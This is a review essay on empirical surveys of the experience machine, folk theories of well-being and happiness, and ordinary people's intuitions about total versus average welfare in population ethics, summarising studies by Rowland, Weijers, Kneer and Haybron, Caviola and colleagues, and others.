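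In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested whether trained philosophers can ignore the tank and answer the question Nozick meant to ask. He gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the story, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that showed resistance or overactive imagination. One philosopher could not ignore his husband and son, and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad.

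Löhr's classification of reasons is crude, and people may not know why they answered as they did. Still, this evidence gives little support for replacing surveys with expert opinion, especially since most philosophers have probably read about the machine in a textbook that presented refusing as the right answer.

### When the machine makes nobody happier

All the versions so far set reality against pleasure, so they measure how people trade one for the other. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Richard Rowland (2017) thought this was why the debunking argument seemed to work. Someone may believe that reality is good for Boris in itself and still send him to the machine because they value the extra pleasure more. Rowland called this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. This view also fits De Brigard's results, since far more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was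 prison than when it was Monaco.

Rowland rewrote the Boris story to take the extra pleasure away. In the new version, half of Boris's best experiences have come from real life and half from the machine, and he will be equally happy and live equally long whichever he picks. Rowland gave this to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 73 of them (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box by mistake or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant, so only one person seems to have understood the question and preferred the machine.

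The form had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would give. Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that either life would do. Most said that reality mattered in itself. Rowland adds that indifferent participants should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, but the responses were clearly uneven.

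Weijers and Nicholls (2018) named a better objection in *Freebie Problem*. When both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness. Someone might be 95% confident that only pleasure matters and 5% confident that reality matters too. If she chooses the real life for Boris, he loses nothing if hedonism is true and gains if it is false, so she should choose it even though she is very nearly a hedonist. On this account, Rowland's 90% shows that few people are completely certain of hedonism, but not how much they care about reality. The objection also defeats Rowland's point about the boxes, because even people who barely care about reality will all choose it when they give up no happiness by doing so.

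The explanations people wrote are harder to dismiss in this way, since it would be odd for a near-hedonist to write that "reality matters in itself". In the two Boris experiments, 90% chose reality for him when happiness was equal, and 45% did when the machine offered much more happiness. The first figure is hard to reconcile with hedonism, and the second with the view that people value reality above almost any amount of pleasure. Taken together, the simplest reading is that many people give reality some weight but will give it up for enough happiness. We can't calculate how much happiness they would require, because students answered one question and online workers the other.

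Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments still distort comparisons like these. Somebody who writes a real novel or makes a real discovery adds something to the world, and readers may admire that life even if it is no better for the person living it. Weijers and Rowland both asked what was best for Boris himself. If people answered that question, their answers are at most evidence against hedonism, not against welfarism.

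### Friends and family

Smith's point about relationships led Weijers to test them directly. He told 140 American adults on Mechanical Turk that they had been offered a permanent place in a machine, and asked what would be best for them to do for themselves. Life in the machine would be vastly more enjoyable and include enhanced versions of their favourite people, but nobody in it would be real. He told them to ignore the effects on family and friends. Forty-two percent said they should accept.

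Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines, and the reader would have no further contact with them, inside or outside. In this version, 68% said they should accept. Refusals fell from 58% to 32%, a difference far too large to be due to chance, and Weijers concluded that losing one's existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable.

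Attachment to particular people can explain nearly half of the refusals, but this doesn't support the debunkers. Hedonism gives no reason to prefer a real friend to a better simulation that one can't tell apart from him, so a person who stays out to be with her actual friends cares about something besides how her life feels. Weijers had earlier called this preference irrational, arguing that the simulated family would feel the same or better. That assumes that only the feeling matters, which Nozick denied.

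The experiment is itself ambiguous, because in the second version everyone the reader loves is gone, so staying out of the machine means being lonely as well as living in reality. That loneliness alone would make the machine more attractive to a hedonist. Readers may also infer that entering is sensible if their whole family has chosen to do it.

In Weijers's first survey, people were less likely to refuse the machine if they were more interested in virtual reality, had felt more depressed in the past week, or scored high for closed-mindedness on a questionnaire. He thought the closed-mindedness score might really measure a liking for simplicity and certainty. The depression result makes sense on almost any theory, because a depressed person has more to gain. Weijers warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links are probably flukes.

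In the second survey, neither interest in virtual reality nor depression predicted whether people would stay out of the machine. Having supportive relationships narrowly did, and people who had them were less likely to stay out. The same item pointed in the same direction in the first survey. This seems natural in the second survey, where people's friends had all entered the machine, but in the first the friends were still outside, and it is hard to see why people with good friends would be more willing to leave them.

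### Whether a survey can answer the question

Smith's broadest objection was that no survey could settle the matter. Smith argued that someone really facing the machine would feel confused, incredulous and afraid, whereas survey respondents feel none of this and report what their ideal selves would do. Because nobody has ever faced such a machine, Smith concluded that there are no suitable people to survey.

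Weijers (2012), in *We Can Test the Experience Machine*, replied that the interesting question is what people think would be good for them, and that fear and confusion would make their judgment worse. He added that if calm respondents can't assess the machine, neither can calm philosophers, so Smith's objection would defeat Nozick's argument as well as the surveys. Smith (2012), in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, answered that Nozick and De Brigard did ask what people would choose, and that Weijers had just assumed that calmer judgments were the ones to study. Smith accepted that the limits he described also apply to many moral thought experiments.

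Smith's objection is a good reason not to use these percentages to predict how many people would use an experience machine. But it has much less force against the Boris questions, which ask for a judgment about someone else's good, and less still against questions about which of two societies is better, since people normally answer those by reflection alone.

Arrieta Zefferino studied the same question without the experience machine in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*. Participants made choices for another person whose beliefs differed from the truth, and only 22% treated that person's welfare as depending on beliefs alone.

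### From one life to everybody's

People who refuse the machine for themselves may still judge societies purely by the total pleasure in them. Suppose a convinced hedonist wants as much happiness in the world as possible, and everyone else still lives in ordinary reality. She can make one person blissful by plugging in, or two by staying out and persuading two others to plug in. Buscicchi uses this case to argue that a hedonistic utilitarian should normally refuse, at least until everyone else is inside. The hedonist's refusal is therefore not evidence against hedonism or against adding up happiness.

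Conversely, a student might decide that the machine is best for Boris, and for each of a million others in his position, yet think that a society of them all floating in separate tanks is a poor one, because nobody in it loves a real person, governs, or brings up the next generation. She might be a pluralist about societies, or she might just doubt that the machines would keep working with no one to repair them. Weijers's second relationships survey comes closer to this situation, with a whole circle of family and friends in machines, but participants were still asked only what was best for themselves.

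In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) asked people to judge a future in which every sentient being is connected to a pleasure machine. She objected that Nozick's machine offers too much besides pleasure, possibly including the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, so a person could plug in without being a hedonist. Her machine produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of respondents said this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

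The study was also the first of these surveys at a Chinese university, which makes it one of the few sources of evidence on how people outside the English-speaking world respond. It can't show whether they respond differently to Nozick's machine, because it tested a very different offer. There seem to have been few new surveys since 2020, and even fewer direct replications of De Brigard's or Weijers's experiments in non-Western countries.

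Inglis took the result as support for Nozick's view that most people are not hedonists. Her question asks for a judgment of a whole future, and readers can't say no on the ground that others will need their help. But several things could produce a figure as low as 5.3%. Some people may have found the constant high disgusting, or imagined that it would become boring, even though the story rules out boredom. Buscicchi suggests that making the machine universal may prompt a moral judgment rather than remove one, because people tend to think moral rules, unlike personal tastes, apply to everybody. The question also combined "is it good?" with "should we try to bring it about?", and someone could hesitate over the second because of what connecting every creature on Earth would take.

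The answer also provides little evidence about whether people value truth. Inglis's machine doesn't simulate a world, so nobody connected to it is living in a false one. They do lack friendship, knowledge, achievement and nearly everything else that fills a human life, so a welfarist who rejects hedonism can attribute the low figure to how badly each of those lives would go.

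## What people count as a good life

Suppose a thousand people live in experience machines, each with a happiness of 9, and another thousand live in the real world, each with a happiness of 6. Ann and Ben both think the real society is better. Ann thinks living in the real world adds 4 to a person's welfare, so she counts total welfare as 9,000 in the machines and 10,000 in the real world. She rejects hedonism but is still a welfarist, because she can rank the societies by adding up welfare. Ben thinks welfare is just happiness, so his totals are 9,000 and 6,000. He prefers the real society anyway because he thinks a society built on illusion is a bad one, which makes him a pluralist about societies.

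We can't distinguish Ann's view from Ben's until we know what each of them counts as welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI systems, draws a conclusion like Ann's from the experience machine, which it presents as an argument for desire theories or objective list theories. Whether ordinary people think like Ann, and how much weight they give to anything besides happiness, are empirical questions.

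### Happiness, desires and achievement

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024) tested all three families of theories against one another. They had found no earlier experiment that did so. They recruited 1,253 people through Mechanical Turk, and each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The stories varied his happiness, whether he had wanted his career, or how much he achieved.

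In one set of painter stories, Richard is celebrated around the world, and is either happy throughout his life, neither happy nor sad, or sad throughout. In another, he has always wanted to paint, has no particular wish to, or wanted to be a professional athlete instead. In the third, he is happy and cares nothing for recognition, and his work becomes world famous, has mixed success or remains almost unknown. Participants rated how well Richard's life went for him, from 1 to 7. The averages across the three careers were:

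| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Desire satisfaction | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Going from low to high raised the rating by 2.8 points for happiness, 1.3 for achievement and 1.0 for desire satisfaction. Happiness's lead came almost entirely from the difference between low and neutral. Going from neutral to high added 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 points respectively, so readers thought sadness was much worse for Richard than failure, but didn't think happiness was much better for him than fame. Ratings this close to 7 also left little room for differences to show. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may matter most to people when someone is miserable, and less once he is comfortable, though they didn't design the study to test this. If they are right, other goods count about as much as happiness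 when an experimenter compares two fairly contented societies.

The achievement stories are the most awkward for a hedonist. Richard is happy whether or not he becomes famous, and he doesn't care about recognition, so neither his feelings nor his desires explain why fame would make his life better. Readers may have assumed that the famous painter was happier, although the stories mentioned his happiness several times to prevent this. They may also have been thinking about money, since the unknown painter has to support himself by other means.

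In the second study, 1,128 people read stories that set happiness against one of the other goods. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, goes bowling with her friends and feels good from morning to night, but wishes she were a famous ballerina in Paris. In the reverse story, she is that ballerina and would choose the same life again, but feels bad most of the time. Other versions set happiness against achievement, or were about a doctor or a businesswoman. The average ratings were 5.57 for people who were happy but hadn't got what they wanted, 5.02 for people who were happy but unsuccessful, 3.89 for people who were successful but unhappy, and 3.71 for people who had what they wanted but were unhappy.

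Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that laypeople count all three goods as part of well-being and give happiness the most weight. They call the first finding "pluralism", but it is pluralism about what welfare contains. A welfarist can accept it and still judge societies by welfare alone.

The researchers are cautious about the second finding because they can't be sure that Jenny is as happy in one version of their stories as she is successful or satisfied in the other. This is a serious worry, since the unhappy Jenny is sad, angry or irritable most of the time, whereas the happy Jenny lacks only fame and celebrity parties. A story about a happy woman who had always longed for a child but never had one might have given a different result. The stories also concern what Jenny actually wants, not what she would want with full information, although nothing in them suggests that she is making a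 mistake. Some readers may also have taken the question of how well her life is going to mean how happy she is.

For these reasons, the researchers put more trust in a regression that predicted how well the person's life was going from participants' ratings of the person's happiness, desire satisfaction and success. In the stories about achievement, the standardised weights were 0.57 for happiness, 0.41 for desire satisfaction and 0.20 for success. In the stories about desires, they were 0.66, 0.09 and 0.18 respectively. Happiness had the largest weight in both sets of stories, but the weight on desire satisfaction was more than three quarters lower in the second, so it would be unwise to apply these numbers to whole societies.

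The averages also don't establish what individual participants believed. Each participant read only one story, so the averages would look much the same if everyone held a mixed view or if some were strict hedonists and others cared only about success.

Philosophers seem to lean the other way. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Bronsteen and colleagues discuss, 53% accepted an objective list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism. Respondents could accept more than one theory. But many may have taken "hedonism" to mean that *only* pleasure matters, a view that even someone who thinks happiness is the largest part of welfare would reject.

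### A cheerful man whose family despises him

None of these stories concerned truth, which the experience machine takes away. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested whether truth matters with a story about a man much like the deceived husband Nozick described in 1989. He is cheerful and satisfied with his life, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning of the deception.

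When participants judged a man's life, his state of mind mattered most, whichever words the question used. For about two thirds of them, his actual circumstances had no effect on whether they considered him "happy". Circumstances had a substantially larger effect on whether participants said he was "doing well" or had a "good life" or an "enviable life". In further experiments, Kneer and Haybron paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances again had a sizeable effect, though a much smaller one than feelings did. Kneer and Haybron concluded that most people treat being happy as one part of well-being rather than the whole of it.

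This agrees with Dan Haybron's earlier, more informal surveys. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, he reported that hedonism about well-being is probably not a majority view, and that answers depend heavily on subtle differences in wording. That sensitivity need not mean that people construct their answers on the spot. A reader who says that the deceived man is happy but isn't doing well is being consistent, because whether he is happy and whether he is doing well are different questions.

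So when an experimenter writes that the members of two societies are equally happy, most readers will probably take this as a statement about how those people feel, and still feel free to think that one group is better off. Ann's position seems to be common.

Some readers also contradict what a story tells them. *Not More than a Feeling* (Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, 2022) described a physicist called John who enjoys working on a problem almost every day for four years, but is dissatisfied with his life because he can't solve it. About 32% of readers said he was satisfied with his life. When the story said he was satisfied but felt bad most of the time, 29% said he was dissatisfied. In a second experiment with 402 people, the average satisfaction rating was 3.86 out of 7 for the John who felt good but was dissatisfied, and 4.26 for the John who felt bad but was satisfied. Readers had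 inferred his satisfaction largely from his mood.

Something similar may have happened with Jenny. Readers told that she is cheerful all day may have concluded that she can't mind much about Paris. If so, they rated her highly partly because they imagined a smaller disappointment than the one in the story.

### Whether a wicked person can be happy

If being good is part of being happy, it is not neutral to describe a society that keeps slaves and one that doesn't as "equally happy". Readers might refuse to believe that the slaveholders are happy at all, and so rate their society's welfare lower.

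*The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) traces the dispute to two results that seemed to conflict. Haybron found that people call a thoroughly deluded man happy but deny that he has well-being, which suggests that "happy" describes a state of mind. Sven Nyholm then compared a doctor in an African field hospital with a doctor in a Nazi death camp, and found that morality affected whether people called them happy.

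Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues took this further in *True Happiness* (2017). In one of their stories, a nurse feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. She gives vitamins to sick children in one version and poisons them in the other. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the person in the story had the feelings described. Among the remaining participants, those who read both versions of a story rated the good person's happiness at 6.48 out of 7 on average and the bad person's at 5.63. Academics who study happiness showed the same pattern. In further studies, the researchers found evidence against attributing the pattern to general bias, a wish to believe that the world is just, or changed beliefs about the person's feelings. They concluded that moral value is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

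*Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, a 2023 draft paper by Kneer and Haybron, reanalyzes the same data by individual participant. Of the participants who read both versions, 67% rated the good and the bad person as equally happy, so a minority produced the whole difference. The proportion giving equal ratings was about 80% for the nurse, but only 50% for a man who rapes his niece. Readers who thought he was less happy often wrote that he had a sick mind or was battling inner demons. A janitor who steals to buy alcohol also scored low, and readers explained that alcoholics are usually unhappy. These readers seem to have applied an ordinary, non-moral idea of happiness to someone they thought was disturbed.

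Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about wrongs that the wrongdoer's own society approves of. Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, where his slaves live in harsh conditions. He has a close family, is cheerful and relaxed, and sleeps well. Bernard, a doctor in the same region, has the same pleasant life. The 164 participants thought Simon, and a cruel warrior in a parallel story, far less moral than their counterparts, but about four in five rated the two men equally happy. When asked outright what "happy" means, about four in five again said it describes only a state of mind.

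Most participants don't seem to treat morality as relevant to happiness, but perhaps a fifth do. A few such participants can shift an average even if nobody else agrees with them.

The follow-up matters more for judging societies. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, asked 283 Americans whether people like Simon and Bernard were happy, were doing well and led a good life. Bad character lowered the ratings by 0.36 standard deviations for "happy" and 0.43 for "doing well", and roughly a quarter of participants accounted for these differences. The drop for "good life" was 1.02 standard deviations, and most participants rated the bad man lower. His average was still near the middle of the scale, so participants weren't using "good life" to mean only a morally good life. Kneer and Haybron think the phrase covers whatever matters in a life, including welfare and morality.

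People asked which society gives its members better lives may therefore consider more than welfare when they answer. Most of these participants thought that Simon was doing as well as Bernard but had a worse life, so they valued something in a life besides how well it goes for the person living it. This makes pluralism about societies less surprising, since people who use more than one standard for a single life could easily do the same for a whole society. However, someone could hold this view of Simon and still rank societies by welfare alone.

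### Happiness against health, money and children

*Would You Choose to be Happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence, from surveys of 6,437 people in Britain and 6,555 in the United States. Most participants compared five pairs of lives. In each pair, one life was higher in happiness, life satisfaction or the sense that one's activities are worthwhile, while the other was better in health, income, family, career or education. For example, participants chose between being satisfied with life but not having enough money to get by, and being dissatisfied but having enough.

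Earlier, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier, and the answers matched 83% of the time. Adler and colleagues point out that this figure may overstate how much people care about happiness. Someone might take the better-paid job for the money and also expect the money to make her happy. They avoided the problem by stating how happy each life was.

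About 60% of answers then favoured the happier or more satisfied life, but the share depended heavily on what people had to give up. In Britain, 77% chose a satisfied life over a successful career and between 61% and 66% chose it over money, children or education, but only 31% chose it over excellent health. Each participant faced all five goods, so we can also see how individuals answered. When the pairs concerned feelings of happiness, between 22% and 33% of participants, depending on the country and the wording, picked the happier life every time, and about 3% never did. Most people would therefore give up happiness for some things but not for others, which the averages from Jenny's and Richard's stories couldn't show.

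A hedonist might still choose health, expecting illness to make her unhappy later or to shorten her life. To check whether the lives were believable, Adler and colleagues asked a separate group how likely it was that anyone would live like that, and few found the combinations very unlikely. But a reader can believe that some sick people are happy and still doubt that she would stay happy if she were sick. Adler and colleagues accept that people may have considered these later effects of illness. They also wrote longer descriptions, in which the illness isn't life-threatening and the two people rate their happiness at 8 and 4 out of 10. Between 46% and 56% of Americans chose the happier life over the healthier one with these descriptions, compared with between 36% and 43% with the shorter ones. The researchers couldn't clearly explain why happiness appealed more in the longer versions. In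 the health comparison, some people may have pictured a fatal disease when they read only that they would have "poor physical health".

The results differed by only one or two percentage points depending on whether people said which life they would choose or which was better. But neither question was limited to what is good for the person living the life. A parent may choose the life with three children for the children's sake, and people may understand "better" as broadly as they understood "good life". In Britain, people with one child at home were 5 percentage points less likely than childless people to choose the happier life, and those with three or more were 10 points less likely. The survey is strong evidence that most people want more than happiness, but weaker evidence that they count the other things as welfare.

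The researchers disagree about what policymakers should do with these preferences. In LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*, Dolan wrote that he was inclined to think people ought not to care about things that don't make them happier, but that some smart people, including his co-authors, would let them pursue other goals.

### Which answers still fit welfarism

Return to the two societies of a thousand people, one in machines and one in the real world, and suppose that everyone within each society is equally well off. A respondent can tell us which life goes better for the person living it, and which society is better. If we assume that a welfarist prefers more welfare for everyone to less, her two answers fit welfarism or conflict with it as follows:

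| Life in the machine, for the person in it | Better society | Fits welfarism? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than real life | Machine | Yes |
| Better than real life | Real | No |
| As good as real life | Neither | Yes |
| As good as real life | Real | No |
| Worse than real life | Real | Yes |
| Worse than real life | Machine | No |

Ann is in the fifth row and Ben is in the second. (If some people gained from the machines and others lost, a welfarist could rank the societies either way, depending on how she weighs gains against losses.)

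Even a hedonist may refuse to plug into the experience machine, so we can't tell from a refusal which row someone belongs in. We could tell that she rejects welfarism only if we knew both how she judges the societies and how she judges the lives in them. None of these experimenters asked the same people for both judgments.

The results do limit how far a welfarist can stretch the idea of welfare to explain people's answers. People probably count achievement as part of welfare, but participants in Bronsteen and colleagues' study gave successful, unhappy people 3.89 and happy, unsuccessful people 5.02, so the typical reader thinks the unhappy achievers are worse off. If most people still preferred a society of miserable high achievers to one of contented people who had achieved little, a welfarist would need some explanation other than achievement's contribution to welfare. She could explain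 the preference much more easily if the achievers were only slightly less happy.

Inglis's pleasure machine is a harder case. Hardly anyone approved of a constant high for every sentient being, which seems odd if happiness is the largest part of welfare. Reuter and colleagues found that readers generally call someone happy if he feels good most of the time, which makes it less likely that people rejected the machine because they don't count a constant high as happiness. A welfarist can explain the result better with Richard's ratings, where happiness added much less above the neutral point than below it. If extra pleasure soon stops making a life much better, it may not make up for everything else the machine takes away. A pluralist can say instead that people would condemn this future however well the lives in it went. Asking Inglis's respondents to rate how well off the creatures in the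 machines were could have helped decide between these explanations.

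## Total or average happiness in populations of different size

People who agree about how well each life goes can still disagree about whether a society is better for having more such lives. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Its two simplest rules are totalism and averagism, and each has a consequence that most philosophers find hard to accept.

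Totalism leads to what Derek Parfit, in 1984, called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice that total, so a totalist must say that theirs is the better world. However happy the first group is, a large enough second group would have a higher total.

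Averagism avoids this problem but has its own. Suppose ten people live in torment at −100 and an eleventh is added at −90. The average rises to about −99, so an averagist has to call this an improvement. Averagism can even favour adding a miserable person over adding happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If 1,000 people are at 100, adding one person at −10 hardly changes the average, while adding 1,000 people at 50 lowers it to 75.

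Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to such cases. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) presented similar cases to ordinary Americans in nine online experiments. The paper reports 5,776 participants in total, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks. Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable).

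### How much suffering a world can contain

The first experiment described a world of 1,000 people. Some always feel as if they are falling in love, and the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. A second group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and their average was 75%.

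This could mean that people give suffering more weight than happiness, or just that torture is more intense than falling in love. In a later version, both experiences were mild and equally intense, so that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. Participants had to accept this before they could continue. The average requirement dropped to 62% for people and 60% for time. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%. So intensity probably explains much of the three-to-one ratio, and a large minority gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

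Another experiment mixed mild and extreme feelings, and the answers are hard to fit to any single weight on suffering. Participants wanted 62% happy people when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, and 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme. If "mild" means 20 points on the scale and "extreme" means 100, someone who simply adds up welfare should ask for 17% in the first case and 83% in the second. Counting suffering eight times as heavily raises the first figure to 62%, but it also raises the second to 98%. Participants' answers moved in the right direction as the intensities changed, but by much less than either calculation requires.

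The economist Stijn Bruers reviewed the paper for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of published research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) argues that some of the results seem contradictory and that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. He suggests, in a passage Reinstein quotes in a summary of the evaluation, asking when the world would be overall *negative*. People may want the same clear margin before they call a world positive or negative. Someone who requires 62% happy people for a positive world might call it negative only below 38%, which would mean she weighs happiness and unhappiness equally. This seems a serious alternative, and the experiments can't exclude it because participants judged only when a world would be positive.

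In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted a world to contain more happiness before they would push a button to create it than before they would call it good.

### Adding one person

Many philosophers think that it is bad to create a miserable person but neutral to create a happy one, a pair of claims called the asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed the second claim by saying that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people".

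Most participants didn't share this view. They rated adding one person to a world of a million people at happiness level 0, using a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding someone at +100 scored 5.06 and adding someone at −100 scored 3.08, so participants judged the happy addition about as good as the unhappy one was bad. In a follow-up with 369 people, the world was initially either empty or home to ten billion people at level 0. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one, while adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14, respectively.

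The size of the starting population doesn't matter to a totalist, because the newcomer adds or subtracts 100 points either way, but it matters greatly to an averagist, because one person changes the average of ten billion by only a hundred-millionth of a point. Participants' answers fell between these two views.

These symmetrical answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, in which suffering seemed to count for more. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from a complete population. Bruers offers a simpler explanation, that people never gave suffering extra weight.

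Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested the asymmetry by asking participants about a couple deciding whether to have a third child. About 74% said that the child's future misery would be a moral reason against having it and that its future happiness would be a reason in favour. Only 12.5% in one study and 15.1% in another gave the asymmetric answer, counting the misery but not the happiness.

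Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that participants may have had other reasons in mind. A happy child might delight her siblings, or the news that she will be happy might relieve the couple's fear of a serious illness, which makes it relevant without making it a reason to create her. Participants could only answer "in favour", "against" or "irrelevant", so they would probably have chosen "in favour" for such reasons. Spears also ran a version stating that everyone else would be just as well off either way, and the answers did not change. But Aaron also notes that when each participant read about only one quality of life, from 0 to 10, no more than about 47% counted even a 10 in favour.

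The 74% may therefore depend partly on letting people compare the happy child with the miserable one. Spears's data suggest this, since participants who considered the miserable child first were more likely to count the other child's happiness. Caviola and colleagues' empty world is less vulnerable to both problems, because it has no parents or siblings to benefit and each participant rated either a happy newcomer or an unhappy one. But a lone person living in bliss in an otherwise empty world is strange to imagine.

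### More people, equally happy

Strict averagists should be indifferent between a small population and a large one if everybody is equally happy. To test whether people judge this way, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to compare pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Both had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger.

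| Everyone is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

At the smallest population size, participants tended to prefer more happy people and fewer unhappy ones, as totalism implies. The preference for more happy people weakened as populations grew and reversed at the largest size, where participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, which neither totalism nor averagism can justify.

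The most likely explanation is that participants were still worried about crowding. Several said so in their comments, even though the instructions ruled out crowding and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to ignoring that instruction. Enthusiasm for the larger civilisation also falls in the neutral row, where nobody's happiness is at stake, which supports this explanation.

Some philosophers, including Thomas Hurka, have explored rules under which extra people matter less in a larger population. Such a rule would fit both the fading preference and the stronger reactions to a newcomer in an empty world. But it can't explain the reversal as long as each extra happy person still adds some value.

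Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* suggests that the growing preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation may become even stronger on astronomical scales. But people also liked neutral civilisations less as their size increased. When the unhappy ratings are subtracted from the neutral ones, the effect of unhappiness falls from 1.61 points at the smallest size to 1.42 at the middle size and 1.16 at the largest. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the trend comes from a general dislike of huge populations. Unhappiness still had a much larger effect than happiness at every size.

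An earlier set of questionnaires, reported in Spears's *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), found that many people, though not all, preferred a larger population living good lives if average well-being fell little or not at all. Several of these studies described people's incomes, so participants had to infer how happy those people were. In another, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. According to Caviola and colleagues' summary, 46% ranked more excellent lives above fewer, 35% ranked more good lives above fewer, and 69% preferred fewer bad lives. Only 12% were indifferent to size, as someone who judges populations by average happiness alone should be. Here too, some participants mentioned overpopulation, and the smaller population was already ten billion, so it isn't surprising that most people didn't prefer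 a larger one.

### Equal totals

The 825 participants in the next experiment strongly preferred a population of 4,000 people at +60 to one of 6,000 people at +40. Both populations have a total happiness of 240,000, so a totalist should have no preference between them. The average response was 2.35 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the 4,000 happier people) to 7 (strong preference for the 6,000). Replacing thousands with millions or billions made almost no difference. Participants who compared populations at −60 and −40 favoured the larger but less unhappy one about as strongly.

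The preference for the 4,000 also counts against the priority-weighted sum. With square-root weighting, the civilisation of 6,000 scores about 37,900 and the civilisation of 4,000 about 31,000. Averagism favours the 4,000, but so does maximin. Everyone within each civilisation is equally happy, so the worst-off member is better off in the smaller one, at +60.

As in Rowland's version of the Boris story, choosing the higher average sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who gives the average very little weight should choose it. The strength of the ratings suggests that people gave the average more weight than that, but a fairer test would require them to give something up for a higher average.

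It is also unclear how many participants knew that the totals were equal. When asked afterwards, 80% identified the civilisation with the better average, but only 47% said the totals were the same. Only 35% of those who read about happy people and 26% of those who read about unhappy people could calculate the first civilisation's total. More than a third gave one person's happiness level, 60 or −60, as the total for all four thousand people.

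The Unjournal's second, anonymous evaluator emphasised this point. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025) describes the evaluator as moderately favourable to the paper overall. But in comments that Reinstein quotes, the evaluator asks whether the answers are real moral intuitions or "merely random behavior" from people forced into a utilitarian framework.

Random answers would have averaged about 4, so that criticism is overstated. Caviola and colleagues also repeated the analysis without anyone who had made a mistake on any of the six questions about averages and totals, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that confusion didn't create the preference, but weaker evidence that people knowingly preferred the average to the total. The remaining participants were a minority, presumably better with numbers than the rest, and they did the calculations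 only after choosing. Someone who can multiply 4,000 by 60 may not think to do so when comparing two civilisations.

The abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) takes the more generous view that ordinary people resist purely arithmetical approaches to population welfare. Some may well object to multiplying average happiness by population size, but Caviola and colleagues doubt that many do, and think people are more likely to be unfamiliar with the calculation.

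### When the total and the average conflict

The next experiment made participants choose between a civilisation that always had 1,000 people at +100 and one with many more people who were less happy. Half the participants had to answer quickly and intuitively, and half had to think "long and hard". Other participants made the same comparisons with unhappy civilisations, starting from 1,000 people at −100. A score of 1 means the civilisation with the better average is definitely better, and 7 means the one with the better total is definitely better.

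| Larger civilisation | Size of its total, compared with the smaller one's | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
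| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

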